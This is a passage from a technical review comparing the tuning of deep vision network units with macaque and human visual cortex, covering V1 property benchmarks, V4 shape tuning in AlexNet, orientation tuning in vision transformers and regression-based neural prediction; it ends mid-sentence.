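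Bootstrapping measures the sampling variation within one laboratory's data. Results from two laboratories can differ by much more than that, as they did when Hubel and Wiesel and De Valois and colleagues measured the share of simple cells in macaque V1. If another laboratory repeated an experiment, its results might well score below 1 against the original, so a network that scores 0.9 may be closer to the highest score the data allow than it looks.

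### What the 736 candidates matched

Single units in some layers had tuning curves much like those of single neurons, with a similar range from sharp to broad. Some units also showed surround suppression. This surprised Marques and colleagues because nearly all the networks pass signals only forwards, whereas researchers attribute suppression in the cortex to sideways and feedback connections.

In ResNet-34, circular variance rose from layer to layer, so the units became less selective for orientation, as neurons do along the primate visual pathway. Surround suppression and the preference for textures over noise also grew with depth.

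For each of the 22 properties, at least one candidate scored above 0.9, and for 19 of them the best score was 0.95 or higher. The other three were the surround suppression index, the preference for textures over noise, and sparseness across textures. The median score among candidates ranged from 0.41 for the diameter of the surround to 0.96 for preferred orientation.

No candidate matched every V1 property. The best composite score was 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across repeated samples. Marques and colleagues considered two explanations. Networks of this kind might be unable to produce certain properties, or they might produce every property but in different layers. The high best scores on individual properties favour the second explanation, although with 736 candidates, some are more likely to match any given histogram by luck.

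Some properties went together across candidates and others traded off.

| Pair of properties | Correlation between their scores |
|---|---|
| Right-angle response ratio and circular variance | 0.87 |
| Surround suppression and frequency bandwidth | 0.04 |
| Best grating size and size of the texture preference (sign removed) | −0.59 |

The high correlation is unsurprising, because both measures depend on the response far from the preferred orientation. The negative correlation shows the difficulty of matching receptive-field size and texture modulation in the same layer. Receptive-field size fits best when a unit can draw on a particular extent of the image, while texture modulation fits best at a different extent and depth. A layer that gets the sizes right therefore tends to get the texture responses wrong, whereas V1 cells have both properties in the same sheet of tissue.

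Six properties of a candidate, including its depth, its field of view and the image region that its units can draw on, accounted for 67% of the variation in composite scores. Most of the difference between good and bad matches therefore came from the choice of layer and image scale. This is a reason to be cautious about ranking networks, because a ranking partly reflects which networks happen to have layers with the right dimensions. The finding is also useful to designers, who can easily change kernel sizes.

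### A Gabor model with the monkeys' variety built in

For comparison, Marques and colleagues built a classical model of V1 that was not trained on images. It has 128 simple-cell and 128 complex-cell channels, each with its own Gabor function, followed by a stage that divides each response by the activity of its neighbours. They drew the Gabor parameters at random from measured distributions, taking preferred orientations and frequencies from macaque recordings and pairs of n_x and n_y values from Ringach's data. They set the strength of the division based on measured surround suppression.

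This model scored 0.90, and the best network scored 0.81. An older Gabor model scored 0.70, lower than many of the networks. Its 72 combinations of orientation, size and frequency were spread over a grid instead of drawn from recordings.

The comparison between 0.90 and 0.81 is not quite even, because the builders of the better Gabor model put in the distributions of preferred orientation, preferred frequency and suppression, which are among the 22 properties they then tested. They also tried 80 versions and reported the best one. A network has to arrive at these distributions by learning to classify photographs. The 0.90 is better read as a reference point for what a fairly simple model can reach when someone copies the variety of the cortex into it by hand. Since the score is below 1, even this model does not fully match the cortex.

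The gap between the two Gabor models is more relevant to diversity. Both apply simple- and complex-cell nonlinearities to the same kind of filter, but one scores 0.20 higher. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the higher-scoring model also has a division stage that accounts for part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from drawing its filters in realistic proportions. A standard V1 filter bank with evenly spaced parameters describes the V1 population poorly.

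The conference abstract *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* reports a similar ordering with a different measure, comparing models with brain scans of eight people who looked at 515 photographs. Brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, so they can't confirm the result for single-cell properties.

### V1-like layers and human-like errors

Marques and colleagues also asked whether a network with a more V1-like layer recognises objects more as people do. They used the choices of 1,472 people, who saw an image for a tenth of a second and then picked which of two objects it contained. The 240 test images showed 24 kinds of object pasted on unrelated backgrounds. For each network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the second-to-last layer, using 2,160 other images, and computed how easily the classifier told each object from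 each alternative.

They measured how easy each discrimination was as d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate), where Z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a bell curve. If people choose "dog" on 90% of the trials that show a particular dog and on 20% of the relevant trials without one, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. With 240 images and 23 possible wrong answers for each, there are 5,520 values for people and 5,520 for the network. They removed the average difficulty of each kind of object and then correlated the two lists. A network scores well if the same individual images are hard for it and for people.

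Across 52 networks, this consistency with people correlated at 0.79 with the composite V1 score (P = 5 × 10⁻¹²). The correlation dropped when the composite included fewer groups of properties. Scores for how well regression predicted the responses of recorded V1 neurons correlated much more weakly with human-like errors.

The P-value assumes 52 independent cases, but these are 13 networks, each tested at four fields of view. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.79 runs from 0.66 to 0.87 with 52 independent cases, but from 0.42 to 0.93 with 13. The 13 networks also overlap a good deal, since six are versions of ResNet. If only the five design families count as separate cases, the interval includes zero.

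Field of view could also create some of the correlation directly. It sets the scale of both the gratings shown to the units and the objects shown to the network, so a poor choice might lower both scores. Overall network quality could contribute too, because a better-designed network could have more realistic early units and more human-like errors without one causing the other. Showing that V1-like units make recognition more human-like would require changing the units while leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

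The scores for individual groups of properties complicate the result further. Response selectivity had little or no correlation with human-like errors, and networks whose orientation tuning was closer to V1's matched human errors less well. V1 is best known for its orientation tuning, so this is hard to reconcile with any simple claim that V1-like receptive fields lead to human-like vision. One possible reason is that Marques and colleagues chose each network's V1 layer by its composite score, and the layer that scores best on the other groups may be too deep to have the best orientation tuning. The negative correlation would then reflect trade-offs between layers and be weak evidence about how useful orientation tuning is for recognition. Testing this explanation would require networks that differ only in orientation tuning, which the data don't include.

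### Later networks on the same properties

All 13 networks date from 2020 or earlier. Brain-Score, a platform that compares submitted models with brain recordings and behaviour, has since adopted the 22 properties as a benchmark, so later models have scores on the same scale.

In the 2023 paper *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler reported that the best earlier score on the platform was 0.816, barely above the 0.81 of 2021. They changed the first stage of a ResNet-50 to imitate the visual system in several ways. Cortical magnification resamples the image so that its centre takes up more of the layer. Local receptive fields give each position its own filters. Centre-surround filters are differences of Gaussians, like many depthwise filters. Tuned normalisation divides each unit's response by 1 plus a weighted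 sum of other channels' responses at the same position, with the heaviest weight on a different channel for each unit.

The best version combined three of the four changes and scored 0.858, against 0.805 for the unmodified ResNet-50. These are the scores by group.

| Group | Unmodified ResNet-50 | Best modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation tuning | 0.893 | 0.894 |
| Spatial frequency tuning | 0.826 | 0.932 |
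| Response selectivity | 0.684 | 0.750 |
| Receptive-field size | 0.832 | 0.851 |
| Surround modulation | 0.820 | 0.775 |
| Texture modulation | 0.786 | 0.858 |
| Response magnitude | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| Average | 0.805 | 0.858 |

About two fifths of the improvement comes from response magnitude. This group of properties matters least for the question of variety, because the conversion to spikes per second already sets the median peak response to the monkeys' value. Orientation tuning didn't change, and surround modulation got slightly worse. Pogoncheff and colleagues describe their top models as the first convolutional networks to approximate all the tested V1 properties accurately. That description is generous for a model that scores 0.75 on response selectivity, and the hand-built Gabor model of 2021 still has a higher average score.

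In the control tests, an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights scored 0.710. Adding divisive normalisation to the untrained network raised this to 0.792, nearly the score of the trained one. An untrained network can therefore reach most of the trained network's score, and training on a million photographs adds about 0.1. The calculation with identical units suggested that scores in the bottom half of the scale mean little, and these results suggest the same for most of the range up to 0.7.

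Pogoncheff and colleagues expected local receptive fields to increase diversity, since units at different positions would no longer share weights. On its own, this change slightly lowered the response selectivity score from 0.684 to 0.648, a difference within the variation between training runs. Removing shared weights evidently doesn't make units more varied in the way V1 cells are, at least under this kind of training.

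They also argue that tuned normalisation makes units more diverse, citing preferred images they synthesised for each channel. The average perceptual distance between pairs of these images, measured by LPIPS, was lower in the normalised network than in the ordinary one. But LPIPS normally rises as images become more different, so a lower value would mean that the preferred images were more alike. Unless they reversed the scale, this result is evidence against their interpretation.

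More recently, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) added the stages before V1 in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. Their model passes images through fixed filters based on the retina and the thalamus (the relay between eye and cortex), then through a fixed bank of Gabor filters, and then into a ResNet-50. They did not tune the combination to score well on V1 properties.

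| Model | All properties | Orientation tuning | Receptive-field size | Surround modulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.637 | 0.822 | 0.214 | 0.389 |
| With Gabor filters | 0.754 | 0.859 | 0.482 | 0.373 |
| With retina, thalamus and Gabor filters | 0.826 | 0.854 | 0.726 | 0.614 |

Nearly all of the second gain is in receptive-field size and surround modulation. When the researchers removed either the normalisation in the added stage or one of the stage's two pathways, these scores fell more than any others. This fits the 2021 finding that surround effects are among the hardest properties to match. An earlier family of networks, reported in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, applies Gabor filters followed by division. These networks also came closer to V1 on contrast and surround effects, but not on every property.

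The added stage has only four channels, which Piper and colleagues fitted to the average responses of cells in the thalamus. They list this lack of diversity among its limitations. The Gabor filters after it vary because their designers built the variety in. A score of 0.826 for such a network shows that V1's properties are compatible with recognising objects fairly well, but it is not evidence that networks learn those properties.

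The two ResNet-50 baselines differ by 0.17, more than either group's best model gained over the best network of 2021. For receptive-field size, one baseline scored 0.832 and the other 0.214. Pogoncheff and colleagues trained theirs on 64 × 64 pixel images and used the best-scoring of 20 layers. Piper and colleagues recorded from the first block, where units draw on a much smaller part of the image. A network's name is therefore a poor guide to how V1-like it is unless the layer and input scale are also given.

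Both groups built on ResNet-50, a design published in 2016, so their scores don't show how well vision transformers or the much larger networks of recent years would do on these 22 properties.

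## Shape tuning in middle layers and orientation tuning in transformers

Gratings reveal little about V4, where many cells prefer pieces of outline such as a point or a curve. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, therefore showed AlexNet the shapes that Pasupathy and Connor had used on macaque V4 in 2001, a set of 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each, or 362 images in all. Recordings of 109 V4 neurons responding to the same images already existed, so the neurons could be compared directly with AlexNet's units.

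Convolutional filters repeat across the image, so in the convolutional layers Pospisil and colleagues recorded only from the central unit of each channel. They also recorded from every unit in the last three layers, which are fully connected (each unit receives input from the whole layer below), for a total of 22,096 units. The first layer's fields are 11 pixels wide, too small for a 32-pixel shape, so the comparison with V4 uses the other seven layers.

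### Curvature at a position on the outline

Pasupathy and Connor's model describes a cell by the piece of outline it prefers. It treats each shape as a list of boundary points. Point j of shape i has a curvature c_ij, from −1 (a sharp dent) to +1 (a sharp point), and an angular position a_ij around the shape's centre, with 0° at the right and 90° at the top. The predicted response is

R_i = k · max_j [ exp(−(c_ij − μ_c)²/2σ_c²) · exp(−(a_ij − μ_a)²/2σ_a²) ]

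Here μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and position, σ_c and σ_a set how far a feature can depart from them, and k scales the result. One V4 cell had μ_c = 1.0, σ_c = 0.39, μ_a = 180° and σ_a = 23°, so it preferred a sharp point on the left.

| Feature on the outline | Curvature factor | Position factor | Predicted response, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp point at the left | 1 | 1 | 100% |
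| Sharp point at the upper left (135°) | 1 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Gentle bulge (curvature 0.3) at the left | 0.20 | 1 | 20% |

A shape with both of the weaker features gets 20%, not 35%, because the model takes the best feature and ignores the rest.

For each unit, Pospisil and colleagues tried 65,536 combinations of the four tuning parameters and kept the one whose predictions correlated best with the unit's responses. That correlation, r, measures how well the model describes the unit.

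### How many units fit

The median V4 neuron had an r of 0.48. The median AlexNet unit had a slightly higher r in every layer from the second on, but neurons, unlike AlexNet units, respond variably to the same image. Correcting for this variability raised the V4 median above that of every layer. The best units reached about 0.77 and the best V4 neuron reached 0.80.

When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses across the 362 shapes, the fits became very poor, so the model can't fit arbitrary responses. They also tested an AlexNet with random weights. About 14% of its units had an r above 0.5, higher than the uncorrected median for V4, though none reached the top of the trained network's range. A moderately good fit is therefore weak evidence that a unit has learned anything like V4 tuning, and only the best fits distinguish the trained network from the random one.

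The 2018 paper sets no cutoff between V4-like units and the rest, so it gives no single figure for their share. An earlier abstract, *Comparing the brainʼs representation of shape* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2016), reported "a small but significant number" of V4-like units, with more of them in deeper layers. The share would also depend on which units are counted. About 13% of AlexNet's units did not respond to any of the shapes, and another 7% responded to only one. Pospisil and colleagues dropped units whose responses were sparser or denser than any in the V4 sample, so the remaining units fall within the V4 sample's range of sparsity by construction.

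The researchers also matched units to neurons directly, without the curvature model. For each V4 cell, they chose the best of the 22,096 units using four fifths of the shapes and tested it on the rest. The curvature model predicted 56 cells better and a single unit predicted the other 53 better, but the difference was significant for only 21 cells, which split 11 to 10. The two kinds of model mostly explain the same part of each cell's response. Once the researchers removed the part explained by the curvature model, the best unit's median correlation with the remainder was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the curvature model on the full response.

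### Translation invariance

A V4 cell that prefers a point on the left still prefers it when the shape moves within the receptive field. In one cell, responses to 56 shapes at the centre had a correlation of 0.97 with responses to the same shapes a sixth of a field away. Unit 113 in AlexNet's second layer had an excellent curvature fit (r = 0.78, for a sharp point at the upper left), but when the shapes moved 13 pixels to the left, the correlation with its original responses fell to almost zero. It still responded at 87% of its maximum strength in the new position, but it preferred other shapes.

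To score this property, Pospisil and colleagues used

TI = Σ_{i≠j} Cov(p_i, p_j) / Σ_{i≠j} SD(p_i) SD(p_j)

where p_i is the list of a unit's responses to all the shapes at position i. TI is 1 if moving the shapes only scales the responses up or down, and 0 if responses at different positions are unrelated. Positions where the unit barely responds have little weight, which an ordinary average of correlations would not ensure.

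Translation invariance (TI) rose steadily with depth, whereas the curvature fits improved only modestly. Only the last convolutional layer and the three fully connected layers had a median TI at least as high as that of 39 V4 neurons from another study. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2017), in *Evaluating and Interpreting a Convolutional Neural Net as a Model of V4*, had already concluded that units in all layers had V4-like shape tuning, but that only the later layers were invariant enough to count as truly V4-like, a difference that a test with centred shapes alone would have missed.

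Convolutional networks are not position-invariant by design, as Pospisil and colleagues told the paper's reviewers, who thought they were and so found this result unsurprising. Convolution guarantees that a neighbouring unit has the same preference at a shifted position, but not that any one unit keeps its preference when the shape moves. Their data support this. In the random-weight AlexNet, which has the same architecture, units in the fully connected layers very rarely reached even the median TI of the trained network.

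### What the V4-like units prefer in photographs

Pospisil and colleagues took the ten most V4-like units in each layer and searched 50,000 photographs for those that drove them most. Unit 113 preferred lines at one orientation. The test shapes with a point at the upper left contained long contours at that orientation, which explains the good fit. Another second-layer unit responded to lines and textures, such as those on a bedspread, as well as it did to the edges of objects.

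In the third to fifth layers, more units responded to object boundaries. One preferred the rounded lower edges of pale objects, often dogs' paws, and another preferred upward points, such as wolves' ears and steeples. The deepest units were invariant enough to resemble V4 cells but responded to much more than outline. In the second to fourth layers, the best photograph drove the selected units about twice as strongly as the best shape. The ratio rose to four or five in the first two fully connected layers and to more than eight in the last. V4 tuning properties are therefore spread over different depths of AlexNet, much as V1 properties were in the grating tests. Pospisil and colleagues recommend the middle layers as working models of V4, even though most units there are less invariant than V4 cells.

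The match between the units and V4 neurons is also mainly in how well the curvature model fits them. The paper doesn't compare which curvatures and positions the two populations prefer, although the reviewers had asked about the distributions of tuning. Its examples suggest that the deep units' preferences could cover quite a narrow range. All seven fully connected units with published fits prefer a position of either 89° or 112°, near the top of the shape, and a curvature between −0.1 and 0.3. Many of the best-fitting deep units fell into two groups, one for rounded tops (golf balls, bathing caps) and one for a dip between two upward points (foxes, wolves), perhaps because photographs usually show animals the right way up. Seven hand-picked units can't show that the whole population is this narrow, but it would be strange for a population of V4 cells to all prefer the tops of objects.

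### Gratings for vision transformers

AlexNet's early layers are limited to local information, but the early blocks of a vision transformer aren't, so it is less obvious that V1-like tuning should appear in them. Mohan and colleagues designed IRIS to test for it. They showed trained transformers 720 gratings, covering every combination of 36 orientations, five spatial frequencies and four phases, each under a bell-shaped window. They recorded responses at nine depths, from the first block to the last.

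They computed their population score without selecting individual units. For every pair of gratings, they measured the difference between the two activity patterns (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them) and the difference between the two orientations, scaled from 0 for the same orientation to 1 for a right angle. The score is the correlation between these two differences over all pairs. It is high when gratings of similar orientation produce similar activity.

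The unit scores mostly describe features from a sparse autoencoder fitted separately at each block. For each feature, Mohan and colleagues combined the four phases into one response, chose the frequency with the highest selectivity index (1 minus circular variance), and reported that index, the half-width of the tuning curve, and whether the feature passed a significance test. The recruitment score is the share of features that pass.

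### The rise and fall of orientation coding

In most models the population score rose in the early blocks, peaked and then fell.

| Model | Training task | Population score with depth |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | agree with a second copy of the network that sees another view of the same image | stays high to about 60% of the depth |
| OpenCLIP | match photographs with their captions | rises, then falls |
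| DeiT III | classify labelled photographs | rises, then falls |
| AIMv2 | predict the content of an image piece by piece | collapses by 10% of the depth |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | still rising at the last block |

The recruitment score showed a similar pattern. MAE kept the most selective features in deep blocks, and AIMv2 lost them earliest. DINOv3 had more selective features than DINOv2, but DINOv3's were more broadly tuned.

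Half-widths in all the models fell mainly between 15° and 40°, a range Mohan and colleagues call V1-like. They define half-width as the distance from the peak to where the curve drops to half its height above its floor, while Ringach and colleagues measured macaque cells at 71% of the full peak. Converted to the half-height definition using the bell-shaped curve that IRIS fits, with no baseline, the macaque median of 23.5° becomes about 34°, which is within the range but nearer its broad end.

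Mohan and colleagues compare the rise and fall with the primate visual pathway, where orientation selectivity is weak in the retina, peaks in V1 and declines in later areas. But in their own data, a linear readout could recover a grating's orientation from every layer of every model, explaining more than 95% of the variance, even where the population score had dropped. The late layers still carry orientation, but other properties dominate their activity. For example, a layer that starts to separate coarse gratings sharply from fine ones will have a lower population score even if it keeps all its information about orientation.

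### Does the training method explain the differences?

Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than data or architecture. Their best evidence is that models of different sizes from the same family had almost identical profiles when compared by relative depth. The exception is AIMv2, the only family that grows wider but keeps 24 blocks at every size. Its profile changes drastically with size, so the early collapse may be specific to the Large model rather than a result of piece-by-piece prediction.

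The families also differ in their training images. MAE was trained on ImageNet, DINOv2 on 142 million images, and OpenCLIP on about two billion captioned images. To separate the effect of data from that of training method, Mohan and colleagues compared OpenCLIP with two other caption-trained models, MetaCLIP and SigLIP 2. This is a sensible control, but it covers only one of the five methods, and SigLIP 2 differs from OpenCLIP in data, loss function and patch size.

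Architecture can affect tuning when the objective stays fixed, at least in smaller networks. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, 2026) trained eight networks to predict the same recordings from mouse V1, changing only the visual encoder. The units' distributions of orientation selectivity, preferred frequency and phase sensitivity differed between encoders. Two networks predicted the neurons about equally well (correlations of 0.527 and 0.533), but a linear readout of their features identified which of eight grating orientations was shown with 78% accuracy in the first and 61% in the second.

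The population score has a practical use regardless of its resemblance to cortex. In six models, its peak fell at or very near the best block to start fine-tuning from, and the score predicted that block better than eight other measures. Mohan and colleagues also link the score's shape to how well frozen models do on nine visual tasks. DINOv3 did best, while AIMv2 and MAE did poorly, AIMv2 because it loses orientation coding too early and MAE because it never loses it. This evidence is weaker, since an explanation that allows the loss to come either too early or too late would fit many rankings of six models.

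### What the IRIS measures pick up

IRIS averages each unit's response over all image patches, so it doesn't locate the unit's receptive field, whereas the V1 tests on convolutional networks did. The average is closer to the summed response of many cells spread over the whole visual field than to one cell's response. If a coordinate of the residual stream is positive over light bars and negative over dark ones, its responses nearly cancel across a grating with several cycles. Autoencoder features can't be negative, so their responses don't cancel, but averaging still hides any differences between positions.

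The gratings are also coarse. The highest frequency depends on the patch size, and for a model with 14-pixel patches it is 5.25 cycles per image. In a 224-pixel image, one cycle takes up 43 pixels, or three patches. Even if the image covers only 4° of the visual field, the finest grating has 1.3 cycles per degree, whereas V1 cells near the centre of gaze typically prefer about 4. The test therefore does not measure orientation tuning for fine texture inside a patch, the scale that would best suit a V1-like filter.

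A more serious problem is that subtracting the lowest point of each tuning curve inflates the selectivity index. For example, a unit whose response to orientation θ is 10 + cos 2θ varies only between 9 and 11. Its average response is 10 and the oriented part contributes ½, so the index is 0.5/10 = 0.05. Subtracting the minimum of 9 leaves 1 + cos 2θ, which has an average of 1, so the index rises to 0.5.

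| Tuning curve | Range of responses | Index without subtraction | Index with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 10 cos 2θ | 0 to 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 + cos 2θ | 9 to 11 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 0.01 cos 2θ | 9.99 to 10.01 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

The median macaque V1 cell has an index of 0.39 with its baseline left in, so a unit whose response changes by 0.2% looks more selective than the typical V1 neuron. Choosing the frequency with the highest index makes this worse, because that frequency may hardly drive the unit. A physiologist would normally test a cell at the frequency that drives it best.

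The significance test does not exclude such units. It shuffles the orientation labels many times and counts a unit as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffled curves score as high as the real one. Shuffling breaks up a smooth curve, which lowers its score. For 1 + cos 2θ sampled at 36 orientations, shuffled copies score about 0.1 on average, and a shuffled copy's highest score across five frequencies exceeds about 0.26 only one time in twenty. The real curve scores 0.5 whatever its amplitude, so it passes easily. A shuffle test guards against chance patterns in neurons, which fire irregularly. Network activations have no such noise, so nearly any smooth curve with one peak passes, and the recruitment score counts units with even a slight detectable preference.

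Random weights can also produce smooth tuning curves, as the random AlexNet did for shapes, so tuning in a trained network should be compared with tuning in an untrained one. Mohan and colleagues did this for the MLP neurons of one model, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14. Training raised the share of selective neurons above the untrained level in the early and middle blocks and lowered it in the deep ones. The early blocks reached their final state soon after training began, while the deep blocks kept losing selectivity gradually. The differences in recruitment between DINO, MAE and AIMv2 have not been compared with an untrained baseline, and could partly reflect differences in width, patch size or scale of activity.

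### A check with contrast

Tests from human psychophysics offer some independent evidence about the same families. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*, ran nine tests on 45 models, counting raw pixels and a hand-built metric of visible differences. Each test gives an encoder two images, for instance a faint Gabor patch and a plain grey field, and measures the angle between their features. Cai and colleagues used contrasts from half to twice the human threshold and correlated the angle with contrast, expressed as a multiple of that threshold. A correlation of 1 means that the encoder's sensitivity follows the human curve. They did not average features across patches, and their gratings went up to 32 cycles per degree.

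These are the scores for the large models closest to those in IRIS. The last column is an error, so lower is better.

| Encoder | Faint stripes on grey | Stripes added to a grating | Stripes hidden in noise | Error in matching contrast across frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B data) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
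| MAE ViT-L | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP come close to human vision in masking, the loss of visibility when one pattern lies on top of another, but they do poorly at detecting faint stripes on a plain background. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because photographs contain plenty of overlapping patterns but few barely visible ones on uniform grey. Some of the other scores mean little, because only 9 of the 43 networks beat raw pixels at detecting faint stripes across frequencies, and only one, a version of DINOv2, beat them at matching contrast.

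DINOv2's lead over MAE fits the idea that the DINO family has the more brain-like early code, but OpenCLIP does about as well as DINOv2, and Cai and colleagues did not test AIMv2. None of the nine tests varies orientation, so they can't directly confirm the IRIS profiles. They are relevant, though, to the claim that the training method matters more than the data. Two caption-trained models with the same ViT-B/32 architecture, differing mainly in their training images, scored 0.40 and 0.88 for stripes added to a grating, a larger gap than between any two of the large models in the table.

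## Predicting neurons from units, and units from neurons

Gratings and outline shapes test only properties the experimenter thought of in advance. Most comparisons of networks with cortex use photographs instead and don't examine tuning. Researchers check whether a layer's units, taken together, predict how each recorded neuron responds to new images. When people call a network "brain-like", they usually mean it does well on this test.

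### Fitting and scoring a regression

Experimenters show a set of images to an animal and average each neuron's responses over repeated showings. One of the sets behind Brain-Score, described in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), has 2,560 pictures of single objects pasted on random backgrounds. Monkeys saw each for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. The researchers then run the same pictures through the network, record every unit in one layer, and fit a weighted sum of the units to each neuron:

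r̂(x) = Σ_k w_k a_k(x) + b

a_k(x) is the activity of unit k for image x, b is a constant, and each neuron has its own set of weights w_k. Researchers fit the model on some of the images and score each neuron by the correlation between its predicted and recorded responses to the rest. The layer's score is the median across neurons. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and report the best layer.

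A layer has far more units than there are images. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, used a variant of AlexNet whose first stage has 64 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, or about 50,000 units, to predict responses to 450 images. Many different sets of weights then fit the training images perfectly, so the fit needs a further rule to choose among them. Ridge regression minimises

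Σ_x [r(x) − r̂(x)]² + α Σ_k w_k²

where r(x) is the recorded response and α sets how strongly the fit avoids large weights. Another option is partial least squares, which first condenses the units into a few combinations that vary together with the neurons' responses. Yerxa and colleagues used 25 combinations. The version in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* also reduces the layer to 300 dimensions beforehand. Testing on new images guards against overfitting, but it doesn't make the individual weights meaningful.

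Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time it sees the same image. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, from the repeated showings, for instance by correlating the average of one half of the trials with the average of the other. *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), an early version of the study that synthesised images for V1 cells at several target firing rates, reported an average correlation of 0.56 across 355 neurons, where a perfect predictor would have reached 0.851. The ratio of the two is 0.66, and squaring it shows that the model explained about 43% of the variance that any model could explain.

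Ceilings differ between animals. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) used IT recordings from two macaques, with median ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83. A raw correlation of 0.5 would be about 70% of the ceiling in the first monkey and 60% in the second.

*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019) was an early landmark in predicting V1 responses. Cadena and colleagues showed 7,250 photographs and synthesised textures to two awake macaques, and predicted the responses of 166 neurons from the units of VGG-19, a 19-layer network trained to classify photographs. The best layer, the fifth convolution, accounted for about half of the explainable variance. A network trained from scratch to predict the neurons' responses did about as well, and both did better than a linear–nonlinear model and a bank of Gabor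 filters. The units that best predicted V1 were thus several nonlinear steps past the simple filters at the network's input.

A median or mean across all neurons gives little information about how prediction accuracy varies among them. In the 2017 study, the correlation averaged 0.60 for orientation-selective cells and 0.49 for the others, so the model was less accurate for the cells that are further from the textbook description.

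### How a good fit can come from the wrong units

A network can predict a neuron perfectly without containing any unit that resembles it. In an invented example, three neurons each respond to one stripe width, while a network's three units each respond to every width down to some cutoff, as the blob-like V1 cells do.

| Stripes | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
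| Coarse | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fine | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Very fine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 responds only to medium stripes. No single unit does this, but subtracting unit 1's response from unit 2's reproduces neuron 2 exactly, and subtracting unit 2's response from unit 3's reproduces neuron 3. Regression therefore gives the layer a perfect score, although the best single unit has a correlation of only 0.58 with neuron 2 and 0.33 with neuron 3.

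With 50,000 units, combinations that predict a neuron are easy to find even if the network is untrained. Yerxa and colleagues compared several models on recordings of 102 V1 neurons, and an AlexNet trained on labelled photographs predicted them only modestly better than one with random weights. A hand-built bank of filters at five scales and four orientations, followed by simple- and complex-cell nonlinearities, predicted the neurons better than any of the trained networks.

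That last result is the opposite of what researchers found when they compared distributions of tuning properties, where an evenly spaced Gabor bank scored lower than many networks. Such a bank has the wrong proportions of each kind of filter, but regression can correct for that by weighting the filters to fit each neuron. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the two results come from different models and recordings.

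Networks with equal scores can also differ in what their weighted sums depend on. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used networks to predict responses in regions of the human brain and searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter the prediction. For a standard network, a change too small to see could turn a strong predicted response into a weak one. Predictions from networks trained to resist such changes were much more stable.

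Still, the scores carry some information about tuning. Among the eight mouse V1 networks that Lima and colleagues trained, those that predicted neurons' responses better also tended to allow a more accurate linear readout of grating orientation (a correlation of 0.79), but eight networks is a small sample.

### Which parts of the response a model recovers

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, looked for information that a single accuracy score misses. They used brain scans of seven subdivisions of areas V1 to V4 in each hemisphere, taken from eight people who had repeatedly viewed 515 photographs. A region's response to an image is a list of activity values, one for each small volume of tissue (voxel). A pattern across voxels is a direction in the space of such lists.

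The researchers first found the patterns that are reproducible in a person's own brain. They split the repeated scans in half, predicted one half from the other, and gave each pattern j a weight ω_j according to how consistently the prediction recovered it. Next, they predicted the region from another source, either a network or another person's brain, and measured how much of each pattern lay in the space of predicted responses. This coverage is 1 if the source recovers the pattern fully and 0 if it misses it. The summary for the first k patterns is

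coverage(k) = Σ ω_j × (coverage of pattern j) / Σ ω_j

Suppose three patterns have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A source that recovers only the first two has a coverage of 0.9, and one that recovers only the first and third has a coverage of 0.7.

The first three patterns carried 88.6% of the weight on average. Coverage by other people's brains was 0.959 for the strongest pattern and 0.868 for the first ten, which gives a human standard for each region. Sometimes a trained network and the same network with random weights predicted a region about equally well but recovered different patterns.

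This is a useful addition to the score, but brain scans can't measure the diversity of single cells, so the cells could vary widely even if the scans show few reproducible patterns.

### Pairing single units with single neurons

One way to rule out unlikely combinations of units is to pair each neuron with a single unit. Pospisil and colleagues did this for V4 by choosing the best AlexNet unit for each neuron. Their method lets several neurons share a unit and leaves most units unused, so it doesn't test whether the two populations have the same variety. Strict one-to-one matching does test this, but it requires populations of equal size.

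Soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced, removes that requirement. As Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, write it, the score is the largest possible value of

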